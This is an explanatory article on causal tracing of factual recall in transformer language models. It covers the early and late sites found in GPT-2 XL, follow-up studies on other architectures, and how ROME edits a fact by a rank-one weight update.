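# The early-site and late-site pattern in causal traces of factual recall

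## How a transformer processes a named subject, and how causal tracing works

Transformer language models, the neural networks behind GPT and most of today's chatbots, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word piece. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", such a model will usually put "Seattle" next. Seattle doesn't appear in the prompt, so the association must come from the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a procedure for finding which intermediate steps such an answer depends on. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, two places stood out: the early site, in the middle layers at the last word piece of the subject's name, and the late site, in the upper layers at the last word piece of the prompt.

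Researchers disagree about what happens at the early site. On one reading, the layers there store facts about the Space Needle and retrieve them when the name is complete. On another, those layers first build up a broad set of the subject's attributes (subject enrichment), and higher layers then select the one needed to complete the prompt (attribute extraction). On a third, simpler reading, the word pieces of the name act as a lookup key, so another name for the same tower needs its own entry. The way a transformer processes a name helps explain why the same measurements can support all three readings.

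### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. Common words usually form one token each, and rarer words are split into several. Arora's notebook *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (2023), which reruns the first example of Meng and colleagues, shows that GPT-2 splits "The Space Needle" into four tokens: "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The rest of the prompt, "is in the city of", adds five more. The model therefore starts with four separate entries for a name that a reader takes as a unit, and the last of them, "le", has no connection with Seattle by itself.

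The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, by adding an embedding that belongs to the token and another that marks its position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors (GPT-2 XL has 48 layers). The vector that the model holds for one token after one layer is that token's hidden state at that layer. Every layer changes it by addition:

h(layer) = h(layer before) + attention output + MLP output

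All the terms are vectors of the same length, so the state at "le" after twenty layers is its embedding plus twenty attention outputs plus twenty MLP outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and points out that whatever a layer adds to it persists unless a later layer removes it. Because the state is a sum, it is also easy to experiment by deleting or swapping a single term and letting the rest of the computation proceed.

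The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron; some papers write "feed-forward layer") works on one token position at a time, so at "le" its only input is the current state at "le". It multiplies that state by one matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function and multiplies again by a second matrix; the numbers in between are its neurons. Some recent models divide the MLP into many smaller MLPs, or experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) traces facts in two such models, one of which has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight of them per token. In these models, "the MLP output" is a sum over several experts.

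Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel. A head assigns a weight to its own position and every earlier one, depending on how well the states match, and then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate matrices determine which positions a head draws on and what it carries over from them.

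### Why the last token of the name has a special place

GPT-style models learn by predicting the next token, which would be trivial if they had access to that token. Their attention layers therefore use a mask. Before a head converts its matching scores into weights, the mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Each token can therefore draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

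For the Space Needle, this means that the state at "Space" can reflect only "The Space", which could still become the Space Shuttle or the Space Station. The name is still incomplete at "Need". The model can draw on the whole name only at "le", the last subject token. The embedding of "le" contains only that token and its position, so attention in the lower layers first has to bring in information from "Space" and "Need". Researchers call this joining of several tokens into one representation of a word or name detokenization. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) concentrate on the last subject token because it is the only subject position that attends to all the subject's tokens.

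The mask has a second consequence, which is easy to miss. The words "is in the city of" come after the name, so the hidden states at "le" cannot depend on them. They are exactly the same when the prompt continues "was designed by". Whatever the model computes about the Space Needle at that position, in any layer, it computes before the question has arrived. (The order of the words matters here. In "The city that is home to the Space Needle is", part of the question precedes the name and can influence the states at "le".)

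The model makes its prediction only from the final hidden state at the last token, "of". Some information about the subject must therefore move from the name to "of", and attention is the only component that can carry it. The information doesn't have to pass through "le", the last subject token, because the mask also lets "of" attend directly to "Space" and "Need", and the tokens in between could relay some of it. Experiments were needed to show how much the last subject token matters in practice, because the architecture doesn't imply it.

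### A fact as a triple

Researchers who study factual recall usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o). In the running example, the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is being located in a city, and the object is Seattle. The project page of Meng and colleagues gives another example, (Megan Rapinoe, plays sport professionally, soccer). The prompt expresses the subject and the relation, and the experimenter checks whether the model supplies the object. This check covers only the next token, which Geva and colleagues note may be just the first piece of the answer, such as "Wash" for Washington.

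Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records with a template for each relation, to supply prompts in large numbers. Later work, including that of Lu and colleagues, still uses it. Each record also includes a false object, which serves as a comparison with the true one or as the target when someone tries to rewrite the fact. The tracing experiments use only facts that the model completes correctly, because the method works by restoring a correct answer. Their results therefore describe successful recall and have little bearing on what happens when a model gets a fact wrong.

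### The three runs of causal tracing

Meng and colleagues intervene in the model's computation instead of training a probe, a small classifier that would predict "Seattle" from the hidden state at "le". Probing is simpler, but they object that a successful probe would show only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it. Their idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. They run the model three times.

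In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in the city of" as usual. The experimenter records the probability of "Seattle" and saves every hidden state. With nine tokens and 48 layers, this gives 432 vectors.

In the corrupted run, the model gets the same nine tokens, but the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens and leaves the other five unchanged. Meng and colleagues set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings and ran each prompt ten times with fresh noise. Much weaker noise barely changed the answer, which left too little for the third run to restore. However, Zhang and Nanda (2023) warn in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that noise this strong may push the model outside the inputs it normally handles.

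The third run repeats the corrupted run, except that the experimenter replaces the damaged hidden state at one token and layer, say "le" after layer 15, with the state saved from the clean run. The higher layers at "le" then process the clean state, and later tokens can access it through attention. "Space" and "Need" stay damaged. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state must have carried information the model uses to produce that answer.

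Two differences summarise the outcome:

total effect = P(Seattle, clean run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

indirect effect = P(Seattle, corrupted run with one state restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

In a made-up example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run, and 0.45 when the experimenter restores the state at "le" after layer 15. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, and the indirect effect of that state is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. Restoring one vector out of 432 therefore recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

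Arora's notebook has the real values for a very similar prompt, "The Space Needle is in downtown". GPT-2 XL gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.976 in the clean run and 0.026 after one draw of noise, a total effect of 0.95. The damaged model's most likely continuations are "Los" and "San", then "Seattle", with "Toronto" and "Chicago" close behind. The noise has removed the information about which landmark the prompt names, but not the information that the next word should be a city with an American-style downtown. The model can still guess a large city, so a restored state has to supply the connection to this particular subject. One prompt with one draw of noise proves little, and the effects are smaller over many facts. Even so, restoring a single state at the early site in GPT-2 XL recovers a little under half of the lost probability on average.

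### Reading a causal trace

The experimenter repeats the third run for every combination of token and layer and plots the indirect effects on a grid of tokens against layers. Averaging each cell over many facts gives its average indirect effect.

The effects in individual cells do not add up to the total effect, because neighbouring cells largely measure the same recovery. For example, restoring the state at "le" after layer 15 also repairs most of the state at "le" after layer 16. Restoring the final-layer state at the last token, "of", returns the full clean probability, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. A strong effect in the top layers at "of" was therefore expected, but the early site was surprising because it lies many layers and several tokens before the prediction.

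The same procedure works on the separate terms of the sum if the experimenter restores only the MLP output, or only the attention output, instead of the whole hidden state. Meng and colleagues used this method to associate the early site with MLP layers and the late site with attention. Each layer contributes so little that restoring one hardly changes the answer, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once and plotted the result at the middle of the window. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses such windows for the same reason. A point at layer 20 in an MLP trace therefore covers layers 16 to 25, and the plot doesn't show which of those layers produced the effect, or whether all ten were needed.

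Lu and colleagues measure recovery with the logit difference instead of probabilities. The logit difference is the model's raw score for the true object, before conversion into a probability, minus its raw score for a false one. The indirect effect is the rise in this difference. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", they compare "Virginia" with "Milan".

A large indirect effect at "le" means that restoring the clean state there does much to restore the answer, even while the rest of the name stays damaged. It does not show what the state contains. Restoring the state would bring back "Seattle" whether it already contained the city, perhaps along with the tower's height, architect and opening year, or only identified the name, leaving later layers to retrieve the city.

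### Four other interventions and measurements

To narrow this down, researchers combine causal tracing with other tools:

- Symmetric token replacement corrupts the prompt by exchanging the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, so that the model processes an ordinary sentence; Zhang and Nanda's example replaces "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".
- Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues introduced, blocks one position from attending to another in chosen layers, for instance "of" from attending to "le", and measures how far the right answer drops.
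- Sublayer knockout sets the MLP or attention output at one position to zero over a run of layers, which shows what the hidden state lacks without those terms.
- Projection onto the vocabulary, often called the logit lens, applies the model's final prediction step to a hidden state from a middle layer and lists the tokens that score highest.

Geva and colleagues point out that attention knockout tests where information passes from one position to another, while causal tracing tests where it is located. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable in several model families, including BLOOM and GPT Neo, so a list of meaningless tokens does not prove that a state contains no information.

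### What the key to a fact might be

Something in the name has to trigger whatever the state at "le" contains, and much of the dispute over the early site is about how much of the name does so.

In the simplest case, a single token could be enough to make the model recall a fact. If "Need" in "Space Needle" triggered the recall of Seattle by itself, the same token would also push the model towards Seattle in any other phrase. That seems unlikely for such a common fragment, but much more likely for a rare surname that forms one token and occurs in hardly any other name. Meng and colleagues show some traces in which the decisive state is not at the last subject token, as one would expect if an earlier part of a name is sometimes enough.

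The key could also be the exact token sequence. "The Space Needle" would then lead to Seattle, but the tower's Japanese name would need its own entry. Training would have to establish the location separately for each name. Both of these count as token-keyed lookup.

The most demanding possibility is that the model forms an abstract entity representation, a hidden state that is the same, or works the same, whichever name the prompt uses. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" are aliases, meaning two names for one entity, and they share no tokens. Both would lead to the same state, and a fact attached to that state would be available under either name. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) asks whether individual MLP neurons respond to one token string or to an identity that persists across aliases, acronyms, misspellings and languages.

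A model might do several of these in succession. A low layer could take the exact sequence "The", "Space", "Need", "le" as its key and write an entity state, which a higher layer then uses as the key for retrieving the city. An answer therefore has to include the layer as well as the key. When the model retrieves the fact, is recall keyed to a single token, to the exact token sequence of a name, or to an entity state that several names share?

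## The two-site pattern in GPT-2 XL and in later models

In 2022, Meng and colleagues traced GPT-2 XL, then three years old, and repeated the trace in four other GPT-style models. Later papers extended it to newer model families and to designs that lack attention, MLP layers or the causal mask. Researchers have found the early site at the last subject token in every model where they have looked for it. Its depth and the role of attention in it vary between models.

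### The original numbers

To find facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, Meng and colleagues filled in CounterFact templates, had the model continue each text by always taking the most likely next token, and kept a text if the continuation named the correct object before any other capitalised word. The prompt was everything up to the object, including any words the model had added. They drew 1,000 of these prompts at random. This is a fairly loose standard for recall, since the model gave the correct answer an average probability of only 27.0%.

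In the corrupted runs that average fell to 8.47%, a loss of about 18.5 points (the main text gives a total effect of 18.6).

| Restored | Where the effect peaks | Indirect effect in the main text | Answer probability in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points | 15.0% |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points | 15.0% |
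| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token, around layer 32 | not given | 16.5% |

The main text and the appendix give different figures for the best hidden state. The main text gives a gain of 8.7 percentage points, while the appendix gives a rise from 8.47% to 15.0%, which is 6.5 points. Restoring this single vector recovers 47% of the lost probability by the larger figure and 35% by the smaller one. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the MLP outputs, which fits the main text's gain of 6.6 points, so the appendix's hidden-state entry may be a copying error, but that is a guess. The peak is at the same token and layer in both versions.

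The contrast between MLP and attention layers at the last subject token is clearer, since restoring attention outputs there gained at most 1.6 points, a quarter of what restoring MLP outputs gained. At the last prompt token, restoring attention outputs gained more than restoring MLP outputs, with a peak of 16.5%, a gain of 8.0 points. The 95% confidence intervals separate the peaks at both sites from the layers around them.

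The first row of the table isn't directly comparable with the other two. Restoring the state after layer 15 repairs the combined output of layers 0 to 15, whereas restoring a single MLP or attention output leaves the damaged terms from all the other layers in place. Meng and colleagues took the negligible effect of restoring single outputs as a sign that the decisive information accumulates over many layers. With their ten-layer windows, the MLP peak around layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, and the attention peak around layer 32 covers layers 28 to 37.

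Averaging over facts also flattens the peaks, since the most effective layer differs from one fact to the next. Restoring the best window of MLP outputs for each text raises the answer's probability to 23.6% on average, more than four fifths of the way back to the clean run. The best single hidden state at the last subject token gives 19.5%, and the best attention window gives 19.4%. Choosing the best cell from a large grid after seeing the results inflates these numbers somewhat, because chance variation affects which cell is highest. Still, for many individual facts, a short run of MLP layers seems to account for most of the recovery.

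### Freezing the MLP layers

Ordinary causal tracing can't show whether a restored state at "le" already contains the information that the upper attention layers carry to "of", or helps only because it gives the MLP layers above it a clean input.

Meng and colleagues separated the two cases by severing the MLP path. They ran the corrupted prompt once and saved the output of every MLP layer at the last subject token. They then ran the corrupted prompt again and inserted the clean hidden state after one chosen layer, as in ordinary tracing, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their saved values. The clean state could still pass upward through the running sum, and attention could still carry it to later tokens, but it could no longer change what the MLP layers at "le" added.

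The effect of restoring the state disappeared for the lowest layers but hardly changed for higher ones. The paper estimates that this switch comes at about layer 18, close to the peak in the MLP trace. When the researchers held the attention outputs at the same token instead, they found no comparable switch.

Restoring a clean state at a low layer has little effect when the MLP layers above it are severed and cannot respond to it. At the upper layers, the state already contains what the MLPs contribute. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* concludes from this that MLP computation in the middle layers is essential to recalling a fact. The trace alone would support only the weaker claim that restoring MLP outputs helps.

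Each frozen layer still adds the output it computed from a garbled name, so the lower the restored state, the more of these wrong terms are added to it. This interference could cause some of the loss at low layers. The experiment also doesn't show whether the MLP layers retrieve Seattle or only identify the tower.

The thousand facts do not all behave alike, either: for "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive state is at "Mitsubishi".

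### Smaller and larger GPT models

The same 2022 paper traces GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters), GPT-2 Large (774 million), and two models from the research group EleutherAI, GPT-J (6 billion) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). For the two EleutherAI models, it reuses the GPT-2 XL prompts, drops those where the larger model would have predicted a different word, and rescales the noise to the size of each model's embeddings. Both sites appear in all four models. MLP outputs have strong effects at the last subject token, although the effect peaks at different layers in different models.

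In GPT-NeoX, unlike in the smaller models, restoring hidden states at subject tokens before the last one lowered the probability of the right answer. The same restoration had little effect in GPT-2 XL. The paper offers no explanation, but a clean "Space" followed by garbled tokens might point the model towards some other name.

The other change was that restoring attention outputs in the very first layers at the last subject token had a much more visible effect in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues considered two explanations. Attention parameters might play a larger part in storing facts in these models, or the models might have to combine the tokens of a name within a layer or two because they have fewer layers (28 in GPT-J and 44 in GPT-NeoX, against 48 in GPT-2 XL).

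Later in 2022, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the severing experiment on GPT-J with 501 facts that the model completes correctly (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*). Holding the attention outputs at the last subject token in their corrupted state did not shift the curve of indirect effects. Doing the same to the MLP outputs opened a large gap between the severed and original curves, which shrank after layer 8. They concluded that early attention probably recognises and assembles the subject's name and does not mediate the recall of facts about it.

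"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" takes layers 3 to 8 as GPT-J's critical range. These layers are in the lower third of the 28-layer model, whereas the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL is more than a third of the way up. For GPT-NeoX, the paper uses layers 6 to 10 of 44, which is lower still relative to the model's depth. The usual term "middle-layer MLPs" therefore fits GPT-2 XL better than either of these models.

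### Early attention in Qwen models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reported a stronger early-attention effect in Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, than earlier work had found in GPT models. The paper compared 17 models from four families (GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek), using 100 correctly completed CounterFact prompts for each and focusing on the last subject token. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring the early MLP outputs had the expected large effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, restoring early attention outputs also had notably large effects, concentrated in the fourth layer. The paper concludes that Qwen-type models store a substantial part of their factual associations in early attention layers.

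Its severing experiment points the other way. Choe and colleagues severed the layers in which the effect was most concentrated and measured how far the indirect effect fell:

| Model | Fall after severing attention | Fall after severing MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.25% | 83.55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.14% | 83.60% |

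On this measure, Qwen resembles LLaMA, and GPT-2 XL depends on attention the most. The paper attributes the mismatch to the method. If one attention layer fails to deliver some information, another may deliver it by a different route, whereas an MLP layer works on a single position and has no such alternative route.

They therefore used knockout, setting the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero over five consecutive layers. They then took the 50 highest-ranked tokens and measured what share were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, this share dropped sharply when they zeroed early MLP outputs. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, it also dropped sharply when they zeroed early attention outputs.

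Knockout probably can't show where the facts are stored. Without early attention to bring the rest of the name to "le", the model could not identify the subject, and related words would disappear from the list wherever the facts were stored. Researchers had already found the same pattern in GPT-J, where restoring early attention had a strong effect and severing it had almost none. Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that attention was not recalling the facts, while Choe and colleagues took it as a sign that severing attention underestimates its effect. The measurements alone don't show which interpretation is correct.

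The additional models in their appendix make the split between families less tidy:

- The larger Qwen models, up to 14 billion parameters, show both MLP and attention effects at the early site.
- GPT-2 Large also has a clear early attention effect, unlike GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium.
- LLaMA-3.2-3B has no clear attention effect when its outputs are the ones restored, yet it reacts strongly to attention knockout.
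- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gives inconsistent knockout results.

The DeepSeek models are existing Qwen and LLaMA models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger R1 model. Each kept the pattern of its base model. Early attention matters in the Qwen-based ones and has no clear effect in the LLaMA-based one, so the difference seems to arise before this further training.

Depth alone does not explain the effect. If it arose because shallow models had to process a name in one or two attention layers, it should be strongest in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, but that model shows no clear effect. Choe and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the way a model splits subjects into tokens or some feature of its architecture, but say it remains unclear.

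### Models without a causal mask

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also examines Qwen, comparing two ordinary transformers, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over several steps. It has no causal mask, so each position can use information from the tokens both before and after it.

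This removes the most obvious reason for the early site to be at the last token of the name. In LLaDA, "The" and "Space" have access to the whole name and the words after it, just as "le" does, so any of the four tokens could in principle serve as the early site.

To trace these models, the researchers appended eight blank positions to each prompt and measured the probability of the right answer at the first one, in a single pass. The noise and restoration windows followed the original experiment. Both sites appeared in all four models. The early site lay at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers. MLP outputs accounted for most of the effect there, and attention for most of it at the late site.

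The last subject token also matters in LLaDA, a diffusion model that its developers trained from scratch without a causal mask, so the mask cannot fully explain the pattern. Dream, the other diffusion model, is weaker evidence because it began as a copy of Qwen2.5 and may have kept the pattern from that model. Perhaps models combine the parts of a name at its last token because that is where the text shows that the name is complete, but the experiment does not test this.

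The peaks in the diffusion models are much lower, however. The researchers divided each model's facts into thirds by how confident the model was in the clean run, and expressed the peak effect as the share of the lost probability that a restoration recovers:

| Model | Least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaDA-8B | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
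| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| Dream-7B | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

In every model, confidence affects the height of the peak but not its location. Differences in confidence don't explain why the peak is lower in diffusion models than in autoregressive ones. When the researchers compared only facts with similar clean probability, LLaDA's peak was still 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. They infer that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. This may be because each token of a name can attend to the whole name in these models, so several tokens hold partly overlapping information and restoring one of them recovers less.

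Qwen2.5-7B and Dream also showed early attention effects at this site, as expected from the 2025 comparison, but these were secondary to the MLP effect. Together with the results from the larger Qwen models that Choe and colleagues tested, this suggests that early attention in Qwen adds to the MLP site rather than replacing it.

### A model without attention or MLP layers

Mamba departs further from the GPT design. It is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network, and carries information along the text in a running state. It has no attention layers or MLP layers. Each layer is a single block with two paths. The first brings in information from earlier tokens, the second is a gate that scales the first, and a final matrix turns their product into the block's output.

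In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced 400 facts in the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Mamba. Instead of adding noise, they replaced the subject of each prompt, for instance changing Michael Jordan to Pelé in a prompt about the sport he played. The hidden states showed the two-site pattern, with one site in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token and another in the later layers at the last prompt token. At the last prompt token, restoring a state had almost no effect up to layer 46 but fully recovered the answer above that layer.

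Mamba did not show the same split between components as transformers. The path that brings in earlier tokens had strong effects only at the late site, much like attention in a GPT model. No component of Mamba matched the MLP layers, which in a transformer of the same size (Pythia-2.8b) had effects at the early site and not at the late one. Mamba's gate had larger effects at the early site than at the late one, but they were very weak.

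When Sen Sharma and colleagues cut the paths one at a time at the last subject token, each cut reduced the effect of restoring a state below about layer 27. Cutting the whole block's output reduced it most, followed by cutting the gate and then the path from earlier tokens. Because cutting the output also cuts the other two, the ranking is little evidence of where in the block the important step happens.

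Mamba thus shares the two positions and the order of the layers with the GPT models, but lacks the separate MLP and attention layers that supposedly define the sites. A model can evidently process a name at its last token and pass on the answer in late layers without them. Identifying the component responsible for the early site in GPT-2 XL therefore doesn't establish which component is responsible in other architectures.

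### Mixture-of-experts models

Lu and colleagues (2026) traced factual recall in two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, which split each MLP layer into experts. They added noise to the subject and used 128 facts to find the layer whose clean output best restored the right answer. They chose layer 44 of 48 in Qwen3 and layer 19 of 32 in Mixtral, then checked these choices on 128 further facts.

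Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the final token of the prompt, so both results concern the late position. They used the last subject token only as a place to add noise. The Mixtral result is therefore not another instance of the early site, even though layer 19 of 32 is near the middle of the model.

At that final position, restoring layer 44 in Qwen3 raised the score of the true answer relative to a false one by 0.901 on the held-out facts, compared with 0.592 for the next best layer. In Mixtral, the gain was 0.457 at layer 19 and 0.496 at layer 21, which suggests that a broad band of layers contributes. One of the 128 experts in Qwen3's layer accounted for about half of the layer's effect. No single expert stood out in Mixtral, but the pair selected by the router had a larger effect than other pairs.

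These effects come from MLP-type layers at a position where the GPT-2 XL trace found mainly attention effects. The two findings need not conflict, because Lu and colleagues did not restore attention outputs and so have no attention effects to compare with the MLP ones. They also state that their results do not identify where the models store knowledge. Testing whether mixture-of-experts models have an early site would require the same restoration at the last subject token, and they list interventions at other positions as future work.

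## The view that middle-layer MLPs store facts about the subject

Meng and colleagues explained the two sites with the localised factual association hypothesis. They proposed that each middle-layer MLP receives a vector that encodes the subject and outputs properties of that subject that the model memorised in training. These outputs add up over several layers, and attention in the upper layers then copies the sum to the last token of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, MLPs around layer 17 would turn an encoding of the Space Needle at "le" into information that includes Seattle, and attention around layer 32 would copy that information to "of".

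The hypothesis locates a fact in one type of component, within a range of depths and at a single token position. It also includes a bolder conjecture, that the order of the middle layers does not matter and any one of them could store any fact. One way to test this is to change the weights of a single middle layer, which should be able to give the model a new fact about the Space Needle if the conjecture is right.

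### The MLP as a memory

In 2021 Mor Geva and three co-authors proposed that the two matrices of an MLP layer form a key-value memory, which returns a particular value when it receives a matching key. As Meng and colleagues summarise this view, each neuron is an entry in the memory. The first matrix determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the second determines what it adds to the hidden state when active.

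Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as a linear associative memory instead, an idea that goes back to two papers of 1972. The key is now the whole pattern of activity across the layer's neurons, and the value is the layer's whole output. If the columns of K are all the keys and the columns of V the values that belong to them, the matrix W has to satisfy

W K ≈ V

as closely as possible, with the smallest total squared error. A perfect fit is possible while the keys are few and sufficiently different. With more keys than neurons, the matrix has to compromise.

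On this second view, no single neuron needs to store the entry for the Space Needle. The entry is spread over the same weights as everything else in the layer, so it can't be removed by deleting a neuron. It should still be possible to change the matrix's output for one key while leaving its outputs for other keys nearly unchanged.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) makes such a change. Meng and colleagues illustrate it with the new fact that the Space Needle is in Paris. They edit layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, which is at the centre of the MLP effect in the causal trace and close to the layer where the severing experiment showed a switch.

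The first step is to find the key. The model processes a text that ends in the subject's name, and ROME reads the activity of layer 18's neurons at "le". This activity also depends on whatever came before the name, so ROME repeats the reading with different openings, which the model itself generates at random, and takes the average:

k = average over j of k(prefix j + "The Space Needle")

The paper's main text describes 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while its appendix describes 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. Averaging over prefixes slightly raises ROME's overall score on CounterFact, from 86.1 with no prefix to 89.2. Making the prefixes longer or adding more of them makes almost no difference.

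Next comes the value, which ROME finds by search. It replaces the output of layer 18's MLP at "le" with a trial vector z, leaves the weights alone, and adjusts z by gradient descent for up to 20 steps. The search minimises the sum of two terms:

- the average of −log P("Paris") when the prompt about the tower's city follows the various prefixes, which is small when the model confidently answers "Paris";
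- the divergence between the model's new and old predictions after "The Space Needle is a", which is small when the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

The best z becomes the value v. The search only requires v to make the rest of the model output "Paris", so v may not resemble anything the layer would produce by itself for a landmark in Paris. This matters when judging how much a successful edit proves.

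The last step is to write the pair into the matrix. ROME looks for the new matrix W′ that still fits the old pairs as well as possible while returning exactly v for k:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖, subject to W′k = v

Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier Λ (a vector that enforces the constraint) gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. If training left W as the best fit to the old pairs, then WC = VKᵀ. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the unknown values V, and the result is

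W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. To compute it, ROME needs only C, not a list of the model's existing memories. Meng and colleagues estimated C from the neuron activity at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, most of which was probably unrelated to landmarks. An edit takes about two seconds on a single graphics processor.

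The formula also gives the effect on every other key. For some other pattern of activity k₂, the layer's output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle's own key, so the layer now returns v for that key. If another Seattle landmark's key had a fraction of 0.1 (a made-up number), the layer's output for it would move by a tenth of the same vector, perhaps too little to change the answer. The inverse of C gives less weight to directions that are common among keys from ordinary text, so two keys don't count as similar merely because they share those directions.

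### What the edited models answered

Meng and colleagues used the false objects in CounterFact to make 7,500 edits in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J, one at a time. One edit changed the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. They computed three main scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is more likely than the old one in the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation is the same share for reworded prompts. Specificity is measured on prompts about similar subjects for which the old object is correct, such as other organisations based in Ankara, and is the share of these prompts where the old object is still more likely than the new one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low when any of them is low.

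| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
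| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new sentence, made the model give the new answer for neighbouring subjects too. Limiting the size of the weight changes prevented this, but the model then often failed to give the new answer when the prompt was reworded. ROME avoided both problems. Knowledge Neurons, a method that changes the weights of a few neurons associated with a fact, hardly changed the answers. This last result fits the associative-memory view better than the per-neuron view, although the method may have picked the wrong neurons.

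These scores are fairly lenient, because an edit counts as successful even if the new object is only slightly more likely than the old one. The average margins are more informative. After a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the new object was more likely than the old one by 97.9 percentage points in the original prompt and by 62.7 in reworded ones.

Some of the longer texts suggest that the edits do more than insert a word. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond, which the edit had not mentioned. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it described one of his colleagues as a physician but still gave Robert Millikan's field as astronomy and astrophysics. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact than those from constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

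To connect the edits with the causal trace, Meng and colleagues repeated them at different layers and tokens. On average, the edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalisation peaked at layer 18. In a separate experiment, they edited attention weights around layer 33, near the peak of the late site. The model then repeated the new sentence when given the original prompt but did not apply the fact elsewhere. For example, after an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it still described the tower as a symbol of France. They took this as evidence that MLPs recall the fact and attention passes it on. However, they edited the attention layers by constrained fine-tuning, so the comparison changes both the component and the editing method. Constrained fine-tuning also generalised poorly in MLP layers.

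### Tracing effects and successful edits

Tracing and editing results agreed on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether they also agreed for individual facts. If the trace shows where a model stores a fact, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to overwrite there than one whose effect is at other layers.

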